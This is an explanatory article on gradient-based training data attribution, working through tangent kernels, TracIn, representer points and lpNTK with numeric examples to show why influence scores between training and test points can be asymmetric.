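# Training-data influence through gradient kernels: why influence scores can be asymmetric between test and training points

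## What a gradient-based influence score measures

Training data attribution is the task of finding which training examples made a model give a particular output, and how much each contributed. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) start with a test example and a quantity that depends on the model's response to it, usually the output itself or the error in that output. They then assign each training example an influence score, which is a number for its importance to that quantity. Researchers use such scores to look for wrong labels in training data. *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, an informal research note, proposes also using them to rank training images by whether they pushed a network towards the right or the wrong class for an image it misclassifies.

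The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it and see what changes, but doing this for a million examples takes a million retrainings. Gradient-based scores instead use derivatives to estimate how a small training step on one example would change the model's response to another.

This calculation centres on a comparison between two points that gives the same value in either order. But the finished score often depends on the order, so the influence of a on b can differ from the influence of b on a, sometimes in sign. Building a score from its parts shows how this happens.

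### Models, losses and gradient descent

Here, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written w. A large neural network has billions of them. The model takes an input x and returns an output f(x), which for now is a single number, such as a predicted price. A training point i consists of an input and a label, which is the answer the model should give. The model's output on that input is f(i), and the loss, ℓ(i), measures how far that output is from the label.

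The gradient of a quantity, written with the symbol ∇, is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights, one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the quantity changes as that weight goes up. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network: it moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the loss, again and again. One step on training point i is

w_new = w − η·∇ℓ(i)

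where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Practical training takes each step on a batch of examples and averages their gradients, but an average is a sum of single contributions, so the step on one point remains the natural unit.

### One step on one training point

Suppose the algorithm takes that step. What happens to the output at some other input x?

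The loss at i depends on the weights only through the output f(i), so the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

∇ℓ(i) = ℓ′(i)·∇f(i)

The first part, ℓ′(i), is the loss derivative, a single number that measures how example i's loss changes with the model's output on i. Training pushes that output down when ℓ′(i) is positive and up when it is negative. When the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′(i) is the output minus the label.

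The step therefore changes the weights by −η·ℓ′(i)·∇f(i). For a small change in the weights, the output at x changes by approximately the dot product of ∇f(x) with that change (multiply matching entries, then add up the results). Putting the pieces together gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η·ℓ′(i)·Θ(x, i), where Θ(x, i) = ∇f(x)·∇f(i)

The left-hand side is the output influence of i on x. The right-hand side contains the learning rate, the training point's loss derivative, and the tangent kernel Θ. This kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the model's output at two inputs, with both gradients taken at the same weights. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, goes through the same chain-rule steps for infinitely small learning rates. Calder (2021), in *Gradient Kernel Regression*, prefers the name "gradient kernel" because nothing in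 the definition requires a neural network.

For example, let the model be f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. Take a = (1, 1) with label 3, and b = (2, 0) with label −1. The model outputs 2 on both. With half the squared error as the loss, ℓ′(a) = 2 − 3 = −1 and ℓ′(b) = 2 + 1 = 3, while Θ(a, b) = 1·2 + 1·0 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on a moves the weights to (1.1, 1.1), and the output at b rises from 2 to 2.2. The formula gives the same change, −0.1·(−1)·2 = +0.2.

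The agreement is exact there because the model is linear in its weights. For a neural network, the formula leaves an error of order η², and how much that matters has to be tested. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked the corresponding formula for the loss on a digit classifier with three hidden layers and 240,000 weights. Over 100 random test images, the predicted change in loss at each training step correlated with the actual change at 0.978. This is a good result, but each step used a batch of examples, so it confirms the total for each batch and leaves open how well the formula divides the credit among the examples inside it. Accuracy can also decline over many steps. When Wei and colleagues trained finished models further, at first the first-order scores sometimes closely matched the effect of leaving out an example,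 but the match weakened as the extra training went on.

The tangent kernel depends on the weights, so it usually changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, under conditions on the network and the training. In networks of ordinary width it changes, so a value of Θ applies only to one point in training.

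### Why aligned gradients carry influence

The gradient at i describes how strongly and in which direction each weight affects the output at i. A training step on i changes each weight in proportion to its component of that gradient. If the same weights affect the output at x in the same directions, the step moves both outputs the same way. If the two outputs depend on no weights in common, the dot product of their gradients is zero and, to first order, the output at x does not change. If they depend on the same weights with opposite signs, the output at x moves in the opposite direction from the output at i.

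Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use this to define similarity. Two inputs are similar, for a given network, to the extent that changing the output on one unavoidably changes the output on the other. Charpiat and colleagues wanted to explain how a network trained on badly aligned satellite images and building maps could cut the median alignment error from 18 pixels to 3.5 over repeated rounds of training and realignment. Their explanation is that each noisy label also moves the outputs on similar inputs, so much of the noise averages out.

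In an experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples affect one another, a network takes one training step on an image of a handwritten "4". The step raises the probability of "4" for that image. It also raises the probability of "4" for an image of a "9", which looks somewhat like a "4", but hardly changes the predictions for a "0".

### Kernels and kernel machines

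The word "kernel" in "tangent kernel" is a technical claim. A kernel is a function of two inputs that is symmetric and positive semi-definite.

Symmetry means that k(a, b) = k(b, a). A Gram matrix lists the kernel values for every pair of points in a set. For the two points above, the Gram matrix of Θ has rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), and its off-diagonal entries are equal. A matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 4) could not come from a kernel because its off-diagonal entries differ.

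Positive semi-definiteness is less obvious. For two points it means that, whatever numbers c and d one picks, the sum

c²·k(a, a) + 2cd·k(a, b) + d²·k(b, b)

is never negative; for more points, the same holds for the corresponding larger sum. The tangent kernel passes automatically, because with k = Θ this sum is the squared length of the vector c·∇f(a) + d·∇f(b). The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is symmetric but fails: c = 1 and d = −1 give 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. Its off-diagonal entries are too large for its diagonal, as if two arrows of length 1 could have a dot product of 2. (Much of the literature, including *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009), writes "positive definite" for this weaker condition, in which the sum may be zero.)

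*Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) shows that the functions meeting these two conditions are exactly those that equal a dot product φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ maps each input to a vector in a feature space. For the tangent kernel, φ(x) is the gradient ∇f(x). The dot product defines lengths, angles and averages in the feature space, and a learning method can use this geometry by working only with kernel values. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* adds that positive definiteness ensures that standard algorithms such as support vector machines converge to a relevant solution.

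A dot product is the same in either order, so if swapping a and b changes the score, no single rule φ can reproduce it as a dot product. Each point then needs two descriptions, one as a source of influence and one as a receiver. An asymmetric score may still be a good measure of what training does, but it does not place the data in one common space where a and b are simply near or far.

A kernel machine is a model whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of kernel values between the query and each training point:

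f(x) = b₀ + Σ αᵢ·k(x, i)

Hofmann and colleagues give a simple case, a classifier that assigns a new point to whichever of two classes has the nearer average in feature space. Each training point raises its own class's score by an amount proportional to k(x, i). The weights αᵢ must not depend on the query x. Otherwise the definition would exclude almost nothing, since one could choose new weights for each query and produce any value wherever some kernel value was nonzero. With fixed weights, attribution is easy because training point i contributes αᵢ·k(x, i) to the output.

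### A symmetric comparison inside asymmetric scores

A score is symmetric if its value stays the same when the training point and test point swap roles. Θ is symmetric, but output influence may not be.

In the example, a step on a raised the output at b by 0.2. A step on b instead, from the same original weights, moves the weights to (0.4, 1) and lowers the output at a from 2 to 1.4, a change of −0.6. The two influences differ in size and sign even though the tangent kernel is 2 in both directions. Including the influence of each point on itself, the full matrix has rows (0.2, −0.6) and (0.2, −1.2), where the row is the point whose output changes and the column is the point the model trains on. Output influence fails both conditions for a kernel because the off-diagonal entries differ and one diagonal entry is negative, which a squared length cannot be.

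The labels are one source of this asymmetry, since the model's output is too low at a and too high at b, but asymmetry can also arise without them. Charpiat and colleagues define an influence that involves no label and no loss. They take the smallest weight change that raises the output at a by one unit and measure how much it changes the output at b. This influence equals Θ(a, b) divided by Θ(a, a), which is 1 in the example. In the other direction, the divisor is Θ(b, b) and the influence is 0.5. Charpiat and colleagues point out that this measure is not symmetric, although the plain dot product is.

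Whether influence is symmetric depends on what is measured, so two correct results can appear to contradict each other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that the effect of one digit class on another is "not strictly symmetric". Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, start from essentially the same formula, apply it to language models, and prove that the influence of one example on another is symmetric up to terms of order η².

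### The three-factor form

Many gradient-based scores follow one pattern:

score(x, i) = test-side factor at x × gradient comparison of x and i × training-side factor at i

Swapping the two points leaves a symmetric comparison unchanged but changes the outer factors. The table sorts several scores on this basis. Its second row is loss influence, the change in the loss at one labelled point caused by training on another. This follows from output influence because a small change in the output at x changes the loss there by ℓ′(x) times that amount.

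| Score | Test-side factor | Gradient comparison | Training-side factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output influence | 1 | Θ(x, i) | −η·ℓ′(i) |
| Loss influence | ℓ′(x) | Θ(x, i) | −η·ℓ′(i) |
| Label-free influence of Charpiat and colleagues | 1 | Θ(x, i) | 1/Θ(i, i) |
| Change in a classifier's log-probabilities | conversion from raw scores to log-probabilities at x | Θ(x, i), as a matrix | −η × (predicted probabilities − label) at i |

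The last row is for models with several outputs, such as a classifier with one raw score per class. Θ becomes a matrix that compares every output at x with every output at i, and exchanging the points transposes it. The training-side factor becomes a list of the gaps between prediction and label, one for each class. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, uses this version. It analyzes only the first token of the answer, because the effective input for each later token also includes the answer tokens before it.

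For a single-output model, let u be the test-side factor and v the training-side factor. If the gradient comparison is symmetric and nonzero, the score for points x and i is symmetric exactly when u(x)·v(i) = u(i)·v(x). For output influence, u is always 1, so the score is symmetric only when the loss derivatives at the two points are equal. In the example they are −1 and 3, so the score is asymmetric.

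The same reasoning resolves the apparent contradiction. Zhang and colleagues measure the log-probability of the example's own token at each of the two points, and the training step raises that same quantity, so their outer factors are one function applied at two points. The thesis measures the log-probabilities of all classes at the observed image, but only the training image contributes a label, so its outer factors differ.

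Some methods use a middle factor other than Θ at a single moment. The path kernel sums Θ over the whole of training, and influence functions put the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives between the two gradients. Any asymmetry must then come from an outer factor, the middle factor, or the way a method combines many steps.

### Which sign means what

Papers differ on whether a helpful training point scores positive or negative, because the sign is a convention. From here on, influence is the output or loss after a training step on the point minus its value before the step. A positive output influence means the output went up. A negative loss influence means the loss went down, so the training point helped.

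Garima and colleagues use the opposite sign for losses, counting a reduction in loss as positive. They call training examples with positive scores "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the same convention for the dot product of loss gradients. This convention is convenient because a point's score on itself is the squared length of its gradient times the learning rate, which can never be negative.

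Wei and colleagues subtract the result with the training example from the result without it, which also flips the sign. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) multiplies Koh and Liang's influence function by −1/n to get the change in test loss from leaving out one of n training points, so the function itself has the same sign as the convention used here. Some differences are mistakes. *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* starts from a correct gradient step but drops the minus sign in the final formula, which as written implies that training further lowers an output that is already too low.

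## How the loss derivative makes a score symmetric or asymmetric

For a single small training step, loss influence stays the same when the test and training points are swapped, because it contains the loss derivative at both points. Output influence contains only the loss derivative at the training point, so swapping the points generally changes the score.

To keep the learning rate out of the way, take every score per unit of η. Training on a then changes the output at b by −ℓ′(a)·Θ(a, b), and training on b changes the output at a by −ℓ′(b)·Θ(a, b). Dividing one by the other removes the tangent kernel:

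(output influence of a on b) ÷ (output influence of b on a) = ℓ′(a) ÷ ℓ′(b)

The imbalance between the two directions of influence depends only on the two loss derivatives, however complicated the network is. Training on a point that the model fits badly changes the outputs at similar points much more than training on a point that it fits well.

Loss influence is −ℓ′(a)·ℓ′(b)·Θ(a, b) in both directions, which is the negative dot product of the two loss gradients. This symmetry requires labels for both points, gradients computed at the same weights, and a step small enough for the first-order formula to hold.

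### Two points with two labels

Suppose a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, starts at w = 0 and has the loss ½(f − y)². Point a has input 1 and label 1, and point b has input 2 and label 6. The model outputs 0 on both, so ℓ′(a) = −1 and ℓ′(b) = −6. The gradient of the output with respect to w is the input, so Θ(a, b) = 1·2 = 2.

Per unit of learning rate, training on a raises f(b) by 2, while training on b raises f(a) by 12. This 1 to 6 ratio matches the ratio of the loss derivatives at a and b. But a unit change in output changes the loss six times as much at b as at a, so training on either point lowers the other's loss by 12 (2·6 at b and 12·1 at a).

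If only the label of b changes, from 6 to −6, the inputs, the weight and the tangent kernel stay the same, but ℓ′(b) becomes +6.

| Label of b | Change in f(b) from training on a | Change in f(a) from training on b | Change in b's loss from training on a | Change in a's loss from training on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2 | +12 | −12 | −12 |
| −6 | +2 | −12 | +12 | +12 |

With the new label, the output influences have opposite signs. Training on a still raises f(b), but f(b) should now go down to −6, so b's loss rises. Training on b lowers f(a), moving it away from its label of 1, so a's loss rises by the same amount.

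The sign of an output influence therefore indicates only whether the output at the observed point moves up or down. It doesn't indicate whether the move is an improvement, which depends on whether the output was too low or too high. The sign of a loss influence indicates whether the training point is helpful or harmful, but only relative to the observed point's label. If someone mistyped the label of b, a "helpful" training point moves the model towards the typing error. A loss influence alone also doesn't show the direction of the push. The −12 in the table comes from two upward pushes, but two downward pushes could produce the same number.

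Loss influence can also be zero when training on one point changes the model's output at the other. Suppose the label of a is 0, so that the model already fits it exactly and ℓ′(a) = 0. With b's label back at 6, training on b still raises f(a) by 12 per unit of learning rate. But the symmetric loss influence is zero in both directions, because a's loss is at its minimum, where a small change in f(a) doesn't change the loss to first order.

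### When the extra factor matters

For a single-output model and a fixed test point x, each training point's loss influence is its output influence multiplied by ℓ′(x). The two scores therefore rank the training points in the same order if ℓ′(x) is positive and in reverse order if it is negative. The choice between them matters only when one compares scores across test points or uses the score as a symmetric measure of similarity.

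Several published methods differ in which loss terms they include. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, by Yeh, Taly and colleagues, expresses the common scores as a similarity between the test and training points multiplied by loss terms. Influence functions and TracIn (Garima and colleagues) include a loss term for each point. Representer point selection, an earlier method by Yeh and other colleagues, includes only the training point's loss term.

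That method retrains the last layer of a network, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights, until the training objective is stationary. The output for a chosen class is then a sum over the n training points, in which point i contributes

−(1/2λn)·ℓ′(i)·(last-layer activations at i)·(last-layer activations at x)

The retrained layer is thus a kernel machine, and the weight on each training point is its loss derivative times a constant. This is an output influence and it is asymmetric. It has to be, since the weights of a kernel machine may not depend on the query. (When Garima and colleagues describe the method in their appendix, they print the derivative at the test point, which would make the weights depend on the query. Yeh and colleagues print it at the training point, where the derivation puts it.)

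Representer points are called "excitatory" if they raise a class's score and "inhibitory" if they lower it. Garima and colleagues observe that these terms match their own "proponents" and "opponents" when the model classifies the test example correctly, and that the correspondence reverses when it does not. A training point that raises the score of the predicted class helps if the prediction is right and hurts if it is wrong.

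### Several classes

A classifier usually turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out what one training step on a labelled point i does to the log-probabilities of all classes at another input x:

change in log p(x) ≈ −η·A(x)·Θ(x, i)·G(i)

Here G(i) is the residual, the predicted probabilities at i minus the label (1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere), and Θ(x, i) is the tangent kernel in its matrix form. The softmax factor A(x) takes the resulting list of raw-score changes and subtracts their average, weighted by the current probabilities at x, from every entry. Raising all raw scores equally would leave the probabilities alone, and the subtraction removes exactly that part. (One display in the paper's appendix prints the matrix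 A transposed; *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* has it the right way round.)

An example with three classes shows what happens to the asymmetry. The classifier is linear, with separate weights for each class, so Θ is the dot product of the two inputs times the identity matrix. In this example, the dot product is 1. Point c belongs to class 1, and the model gives it class probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Point d belongs to class 3 and gets (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

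The residual at c is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so a step on c changes the raw scores at d by (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) per unit of learning rate. These changes average −0.08 when weighted by d's probabilities. Subtracting this average from each change gives log-probability changes of (0.58, −0.22, −0.12).

The residual at d is (0.2, 0.2, −0.4), and the same calculation for a step on d gives log-probability changes at c of (−0.12, −0.12, 0.48). These have little in common with the changes at d from a step on c, but the loss at each point is minus the log-probability of its own class. The step on c lowers the log-probability of d's class, class 3, by 0.12, and the step on d lowers the log-probability of c's class, class 1, by the same amount. Each step therefore raises the loss at the other point by 0.12.

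The symmetry arises because the row of A(x) for x's own label is the label minus the predicted probabilities, which is −G(x). Looking only at the labelled class therefore replaces the softmax factor with a second residual, and the change in loss becomes −η·G(x)·Θ(x, i)·G(i), with a residual on each side of Θ(x, i). The change in the full list of log-probabilities is not symmetric in this way, because it has a softmax factor on one side and a residual on the other.

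The three factors also change differently during training. In the digit experiments of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the size of Θ was used to rank how strongly digit classes affect one another, and this ranking stayed fairly stable after the first epochs. The residuals changed a great deal because they shrink as the model learns each example. The imbalance between two points is therefore temporary, and it can reverse when the model learns one of them first.

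Ren and Sutherland use the shrinking residual to explain a pattern in language models. They fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, and every 25 updates they measured the log-probability of various other responses to 500 of the prompts. The preferred responses became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them, which the models never trained on, first became slightly more likely and then less likely. Ren and Sutherland argue that training on a response at first also raises the probability of similar responses. As the model learns the training response, its residual shrinks and this effect weakens. Probabilities must still sum to one, so the paraphrases become less likely. The curves fit this explanation well, but they do not separate the effect of the residual from that of the kernel, which also changes somewhat during fine-tuning.

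Changing the loss changes the residual but not the softmax factor. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains on a preferred and a rejected response together, and its residual pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down. When the rejected response is already unlikely, pushing it down further moves most of the displaced probability to whatever the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Over eight epochs of such training, the log-probability of the response built from the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63, even though no one had marked that response as good.

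With many classes, a single training step raises some outputs and lowers others, so the direction of its effect depends on which class is considered. *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* defines a training image as a bad influence if it lowers the probability of the correct class or raises the probability of the class that the network wrongly chose. These two effects always occur together when there are only two classes, but with three or more, an image can raise both probabilities at the expense of a third class, which makes it both a good and a bad influence under these definitions.

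For text, each position in a response has its own residual, and Ren and Sutherland sum the effects of all trained positions on each observed position. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* can limit its analysis to the first token because that token largely determines whether a model refuses.

### Putting the label into the kernel

In *lpNTK*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2024) propose a symmetric score that takes account of labels but keeps only the signs of the residuals.

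Their starting point is a shortcut called the pseudo neural tangent kernel, or pNTK, which boils the matrix Θ(x, i) down to a single number by adding up its entries and dividing by the number of classes, K. It takes no account of labels. The labelled version, lpNTK, gives each example a list of signs s, with +1 for the class of its label and −1 for every other class. These are the signs of label minus prediction. The score is

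lpNTK = (1/K)·s(x)·Θ(x, i)·s(i)

The score is a dot product of two feature vectors, each built by the same rule from one example's signs and gradients. This makes it a kernel on labelled examples rather than on images alone, because relabelling an image changes its feature vector. Guo and colleagues call two examples interchangeable if their score is positive, unrelated if it is about zero, and contradictory if it is negative.

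Guo and colleagues discard the sizes of the residuals because a network quickly learns a large group of similar examples, after which all their residuals are close to zero. A score that kept the sizes would then make these examples look unrelated, even though they are the most alike. This is a fair argument if the aim is to measure similarity, but without the sizes, lpNTK no longer measures how much a training step would change anything.

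Their main experiment tests whether the labels are worth including in the score. They call an example redundant if another example has a higher score with it than it has with itself. They removed the redundant images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained networks on the rest and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs.

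| Training set | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.31% | 93.28% |
| Without images redundant under pNTK | 99.27% | 90.93% |
| Without images redundant under lpNTK | 99.30% | 93.17% |

Removing images by the unlabelled score lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.35 percentage points. Removing them by the labelled score lowered it by 0.11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.153). The result supports using labels to choose which images to drop. It is weaker evidence about influence between pairs of images, because a retrained network's accuracy depends on the whole set of removed images, including its size. In a further test, Guo and colleagues also dropped a random tenth of the largest cluster of similar images. With about 20% of the data removed in total, accuracy was slightly higher than with the full set, at 99.37% and 93.55%.

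A more basic problem is that the list of signs doesn't sum to zero. A real residual does, because the probabilities and the label each sum to one, but with ten classes the signs sum to −8. Suppose a linear ten-class classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1, and two inputs have different labels and a dot product of 1. Their lists of signs agree in eight places and disagree in two, so lpNTK is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and the pair counts as interchangeable. Yet training on either example raises the loss of the other by 0.1 per unit of learning rate. Two examples with the same label would score 1, so lpNTK still ranks the pairs sensibly, but it gives the pair with different labels the wrong sign. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found contradictory pairs to be rare in practice.

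Guo and colleagues did use a better list for one task, predicting when a network would forget an example it had just classified correctly. Its entries are 1 − 1/K for the labelled class and −1/K for the others, which is label minus prediction for a model that gives every class the same probability. In the linear example, this list gives −0.01, which has the correct sign. On CIFAR-10, it correctly predicted 69.5% of the forgetting events, and 49.5% of the events it predicted actually occurred. On MNIST, the figures were 59.0% and 42.7%. Guo and colleagues report that this is significantly better than random guessing.

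### When the test point has no label

All the symmetric scores so far need a label at both points, but a new input has no label. A loss-based score therefore cannot be computed for that input until someone supplies one. Output influence can still be computed, because it never uses a label at the observed point.

If a test point has no label, its loss can be computed using the model's own prediction, a label drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities, or a target answer that the investigator cares about. The choice can change both the size and the sign of the influence. In the one-weight example without b's label, training on a lowers b's loss by 12 per unit of learning rate if the investigator supplies a label of 6, lowers it by 2 if the label is 1, and raises it by 12 if the label is −6. Using the model's own prediction as the label gives ℓ′(b) = 0, so every training point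 has a loss influence of zero on b.

Classifiers avoid that last result because the predicted class normally has a probability below 1, which leaves some residual, though it can be tiny. Suppose a two-class model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. The loss derivative with respect to the log-odds of class 1 is 0.9 minus the label, so it is −0.1 if we choose the predicted class as the label and +0.9 if we choose the other class. Choosing the other class therefore makes every score nine times as large and reverses its sign.

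If the label is drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, the sign of the score is random too, and averaging over many draws does not fix this. For a class with predicted probability 0.9, the derivative is −0.1 nine times out of ten and +0.9 one time out of ten, which averages to zero. The same holds for any softmax classifier, because the residual averaged over the model's own probabilities is always zero. Random labels can be used to estimate the typical size of a gradient, but not to tell whether a training point helped.

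In a two-class model, changing the test point's label can rescale the scores or reverse the ranking of training points, but it can't otherwise change their order. With more classes, it can change the order in other ways, because the loss derivative combines the model's outputs differently for each label. In the three-class example, the step on c lowers d's loss by 0.58 if d is labelled class 1, but raises it by 0.22 if d is labelled class 2 and by 0.12 if it is labelled class 3. Another training point might push mainly towards class 2, which would make it the most helpful point under that label and harmful under the others.

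Neither label is a neutral choice, because the score measures something different with each. It shows which training points strengthened the model's prediction if we use the predicted label, and which would have led the model to the correct answer if we use the correct one. Both may be worth knowing when the prediction is wrong.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) treat the quantity at the test point as a free choice, and note that most earlier work uses the loss on the query. They trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that show a particular property, such as a grammatical construction, then checked whether influence scores could be used to find those sentences. One of their rankings uses only the loss on a correct sentence, such as "There are few cars". Another subtracts the influence on a matching incorrect sentence, "There are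 all cars". Since the two sentences differ only in the property under study, the subtraction should cancel the influence of their shared words and topic.

That is a sensible way to pose a narrower question. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues in which the plain loss turned up examples about generic concepts in the query, while a score aimed at the specific trait found it more directly. But this makes the score asymmetric, because the test side contains the difference of two loss gradients, one for each sentence, while a training sentence has a single loss gradient and no incorrect counterpart.

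### The two forms of TracIn

In its ideal form, TracIn assumes that the model trains on one example at a time. The influence of a training example a on a test example b is the total reduction in the loss at b over the steps that used a. A reduction counts as positive, and the scores below keep that sign.

This definition is appealing because it assigns every step to exactly one training example, so the scores of all training examples for b add up to the total fall in b's loss over training.

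The score is also asymmetric by definition. The influence of a on b sums over the training steps on a, so swapping a and b changes which steps are summed and the weights at which they were taken. If b is a test example that the model never trained on, the sum for its influence on a has no terms, and the score is zero however strongly a affected b.

Garima and colleagues then replace each actual reduction in loss with its first-order estimate, η times the dot product of the loss gradients at a and b. With plain gradient descent, this estimate is symmetric at each step, but other optimisers change the update. The total is still asymmetric because it sums only over the steps taken on the training example. The estimate also lets them handle batches, where there is no obvious way to divide an actual change in loss among the examples that jointly caused it.

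Computing the sum would mean replaying the whole of training, so the practical form uses checkpoints:

TracIn score = Σ over checkpoints of η·∇ℓ(a)·∇ℓ(b), with both gradients taken at the checkpoint

Here the sum runs over the same checkpoints for every pair, regardless of which point the algorithm trained on or when, so swapping a and b doesn't change the score. Using the same checkpoints for every pair also makes the method practical to compute.

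The one-weight example, with b's label at 6, shows how much the forms can differ. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2, takes one step on a and then one on b, and saves a single checkpoint at the end.

| Form of TracIn | Influence of a on b | Influence of b on a |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.32 | −0.72 |
| First-order | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Checkpoint | −0.65 | −0.65 |

In the ideal form, a helped b, but b harmed a because the step on b was so large that it moved the output at a from 0.2 to 2.44, well past its label of 1. The first-order estimate does not capture this overshoot. The checkpoint form is computed at the final model, whose output is too high at a and too low at b, so it correctly shows that further small steps on either point would harm the other. But it gives the wrong sign for a's influence on b during the actual training. This case is extreme because it combines a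 large step with a single checkpoint, and more checkpoints would usually bring the forms closer together.

Garima and colleagues defend the checkpoint form on other grounds. The order in which an algorithm visits examples is partly random and would differ in another run, so they consider ignoring it an improvement in a sense. They also interpret the score as an estimate of what a training example would have done if the algorithm had visited it at each checkpoint. This interpretation allows one to score examples that were never in the training data, and it makes symmetry natural, since either point could have been the one visited. Which form is better depends on whether one wants to know what happened in one run or how the data tends to affect training in general.

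Symmetry also has a practical use. The score is a dot product of two vectors, one for each example. Each vector joins the example's loss gradients from all the checkpoints, with each gradient scaled by the square root of its learning rate. Garima and colleagues suggest storing the vectors for the training data and finding influential examples with standard nearest-neighbour search.

Proponents are training examples with positive scores, and opponents are those with negative scores. Garima and colleagues preferred these names to "helpful" and "harmful" because the test example may itself be mislabelled, in which case its proponents pull the model towards a mistake. The terms always refer to a pair, so the same training image can be a proponent of one test image and an opponent of another. In the checkpoint form the relation is mutual, so if a is an opponent of b, then b is an opponent of a.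 In the ideal form it need not be mutual, as the table shows.

Opponents are often similar to the test example. For a network trained on ImageNet, the opponents of a correctly classified church included castles. This fits the sign rule, because when two inputs have a large positive tangent kernel and different labels, training on one usually moves the prediction for the other away from its label. An image with nothing in common with the church would have a score near zero.

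The training-side loss derivative can hide this kind of information. Examples that the model gets wrong have large loss gradients, so they appear as strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples. Garima and colleagues found these examples uninformative and filtered them out before inspecting the lists of proponents and opponents. One test example was a Wikipedia article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister and writer whom the classifier had to label as an office holder. Three articles remained for it after filtering, all labelled as artists. One was about a singer who was also a politician, and another was about a musician whose father was a politician.

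The same property helps TracIn find wrong labels. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and ranked all the images by their influence on themselves. The first fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. But an example's influence on itself is a sum of squared loss-gradient lengths, so a badly fitted example scores high automatically. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether TracIn finds the right influences between different examples.

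Yeh and colleagues therefore prefer to test scores by removing the top-scoring examples, retraining, and checking whether the prediction changes. With this test they found a flaw in TracIn that also comes from the loss derivative. A bias is a weight that a network adds to a result regardless of the input. If it is added directly to the output, its gradient is 1 for every input, so it adds 1 to the tangent kernel of every pair, even two inputs with nothing in common. When the positive and negative loss derivatives across the training data cancel out, the bias never changes and has no effect on the model, yet it still contributes ℓ′(a)·ℓ′(b) to each score.

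Yeh and colleagues left the biases out of the score for a small news classifier. The biases made up 102 of the model's 21,222 weights, not counting the word embeddings. Removing the top proponents then lowered the model's prediction for the correct class by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.036 when the score included the biases. Removing the top opponents raised it by 0.046, compared with 0.011. The score stays symmetric without the biases because it is still a dot product of the remaining gradient entries.

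## Adding up influence over a whole training run

A model is trained over many steps, so explaining its output means adding up each training point's influence on that output over the whole run. In the limit of infinitely small steps, these totals sum exactly to the change in the output during training. Domingos used this result to argue that every model learned by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine. If that were strictly true, a single symmetric function would measure how closely each training point matches a query.

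The sum is correct, but a kernel machine needs both a symmetric kernel and weights that do not depend on the query. The loss derivative at each training point changes during training, so including it in the kernel usually makes the kernel asymmetric, while including it in the weights usually makes them depend on the query.

### From one step to the final output

Suppose every step uses all the training points, and let the learning rate shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows to match. Training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps so far. In the limit, the weights follow a smooth path at the rate

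dw/dt = −Σ ∇ℓ(i)

where the sum runs over the training points. By the chain rule, the output at a query x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt. Splitting each loss gradient into ℓ′(i)·∇f(i), as for a single step, gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ ℓ′ₜ(i)·Θₜ(x, i)

The subscript t means that both quantities use the weights at time t. Adding up the changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives the final output:

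f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ ℓ′ₜ(i)·Θₜ(x, i) dt

Each training point's term in this additive formula is its total output influence on x. The terms sum to the difference between the trained model's output and the initial model's. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) prove in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the formula also holds for finite steps, up to an error of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates.

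As before, the one-weight model is f(x) = wx, point a has input 1 and label 1, point b has input 2 and label 6, the loss is half the squared error, and w starts at 0. The weight settles at 2.6, a compromise between fitting a and fitting b. By time 2, the output at a has risen from 0 to 2.60, with b contributing +5.28 and a contributing −2.68. The contribution of a is negative because the output at a passed its label of 1 early on, and from then on training on a pushed the output down.

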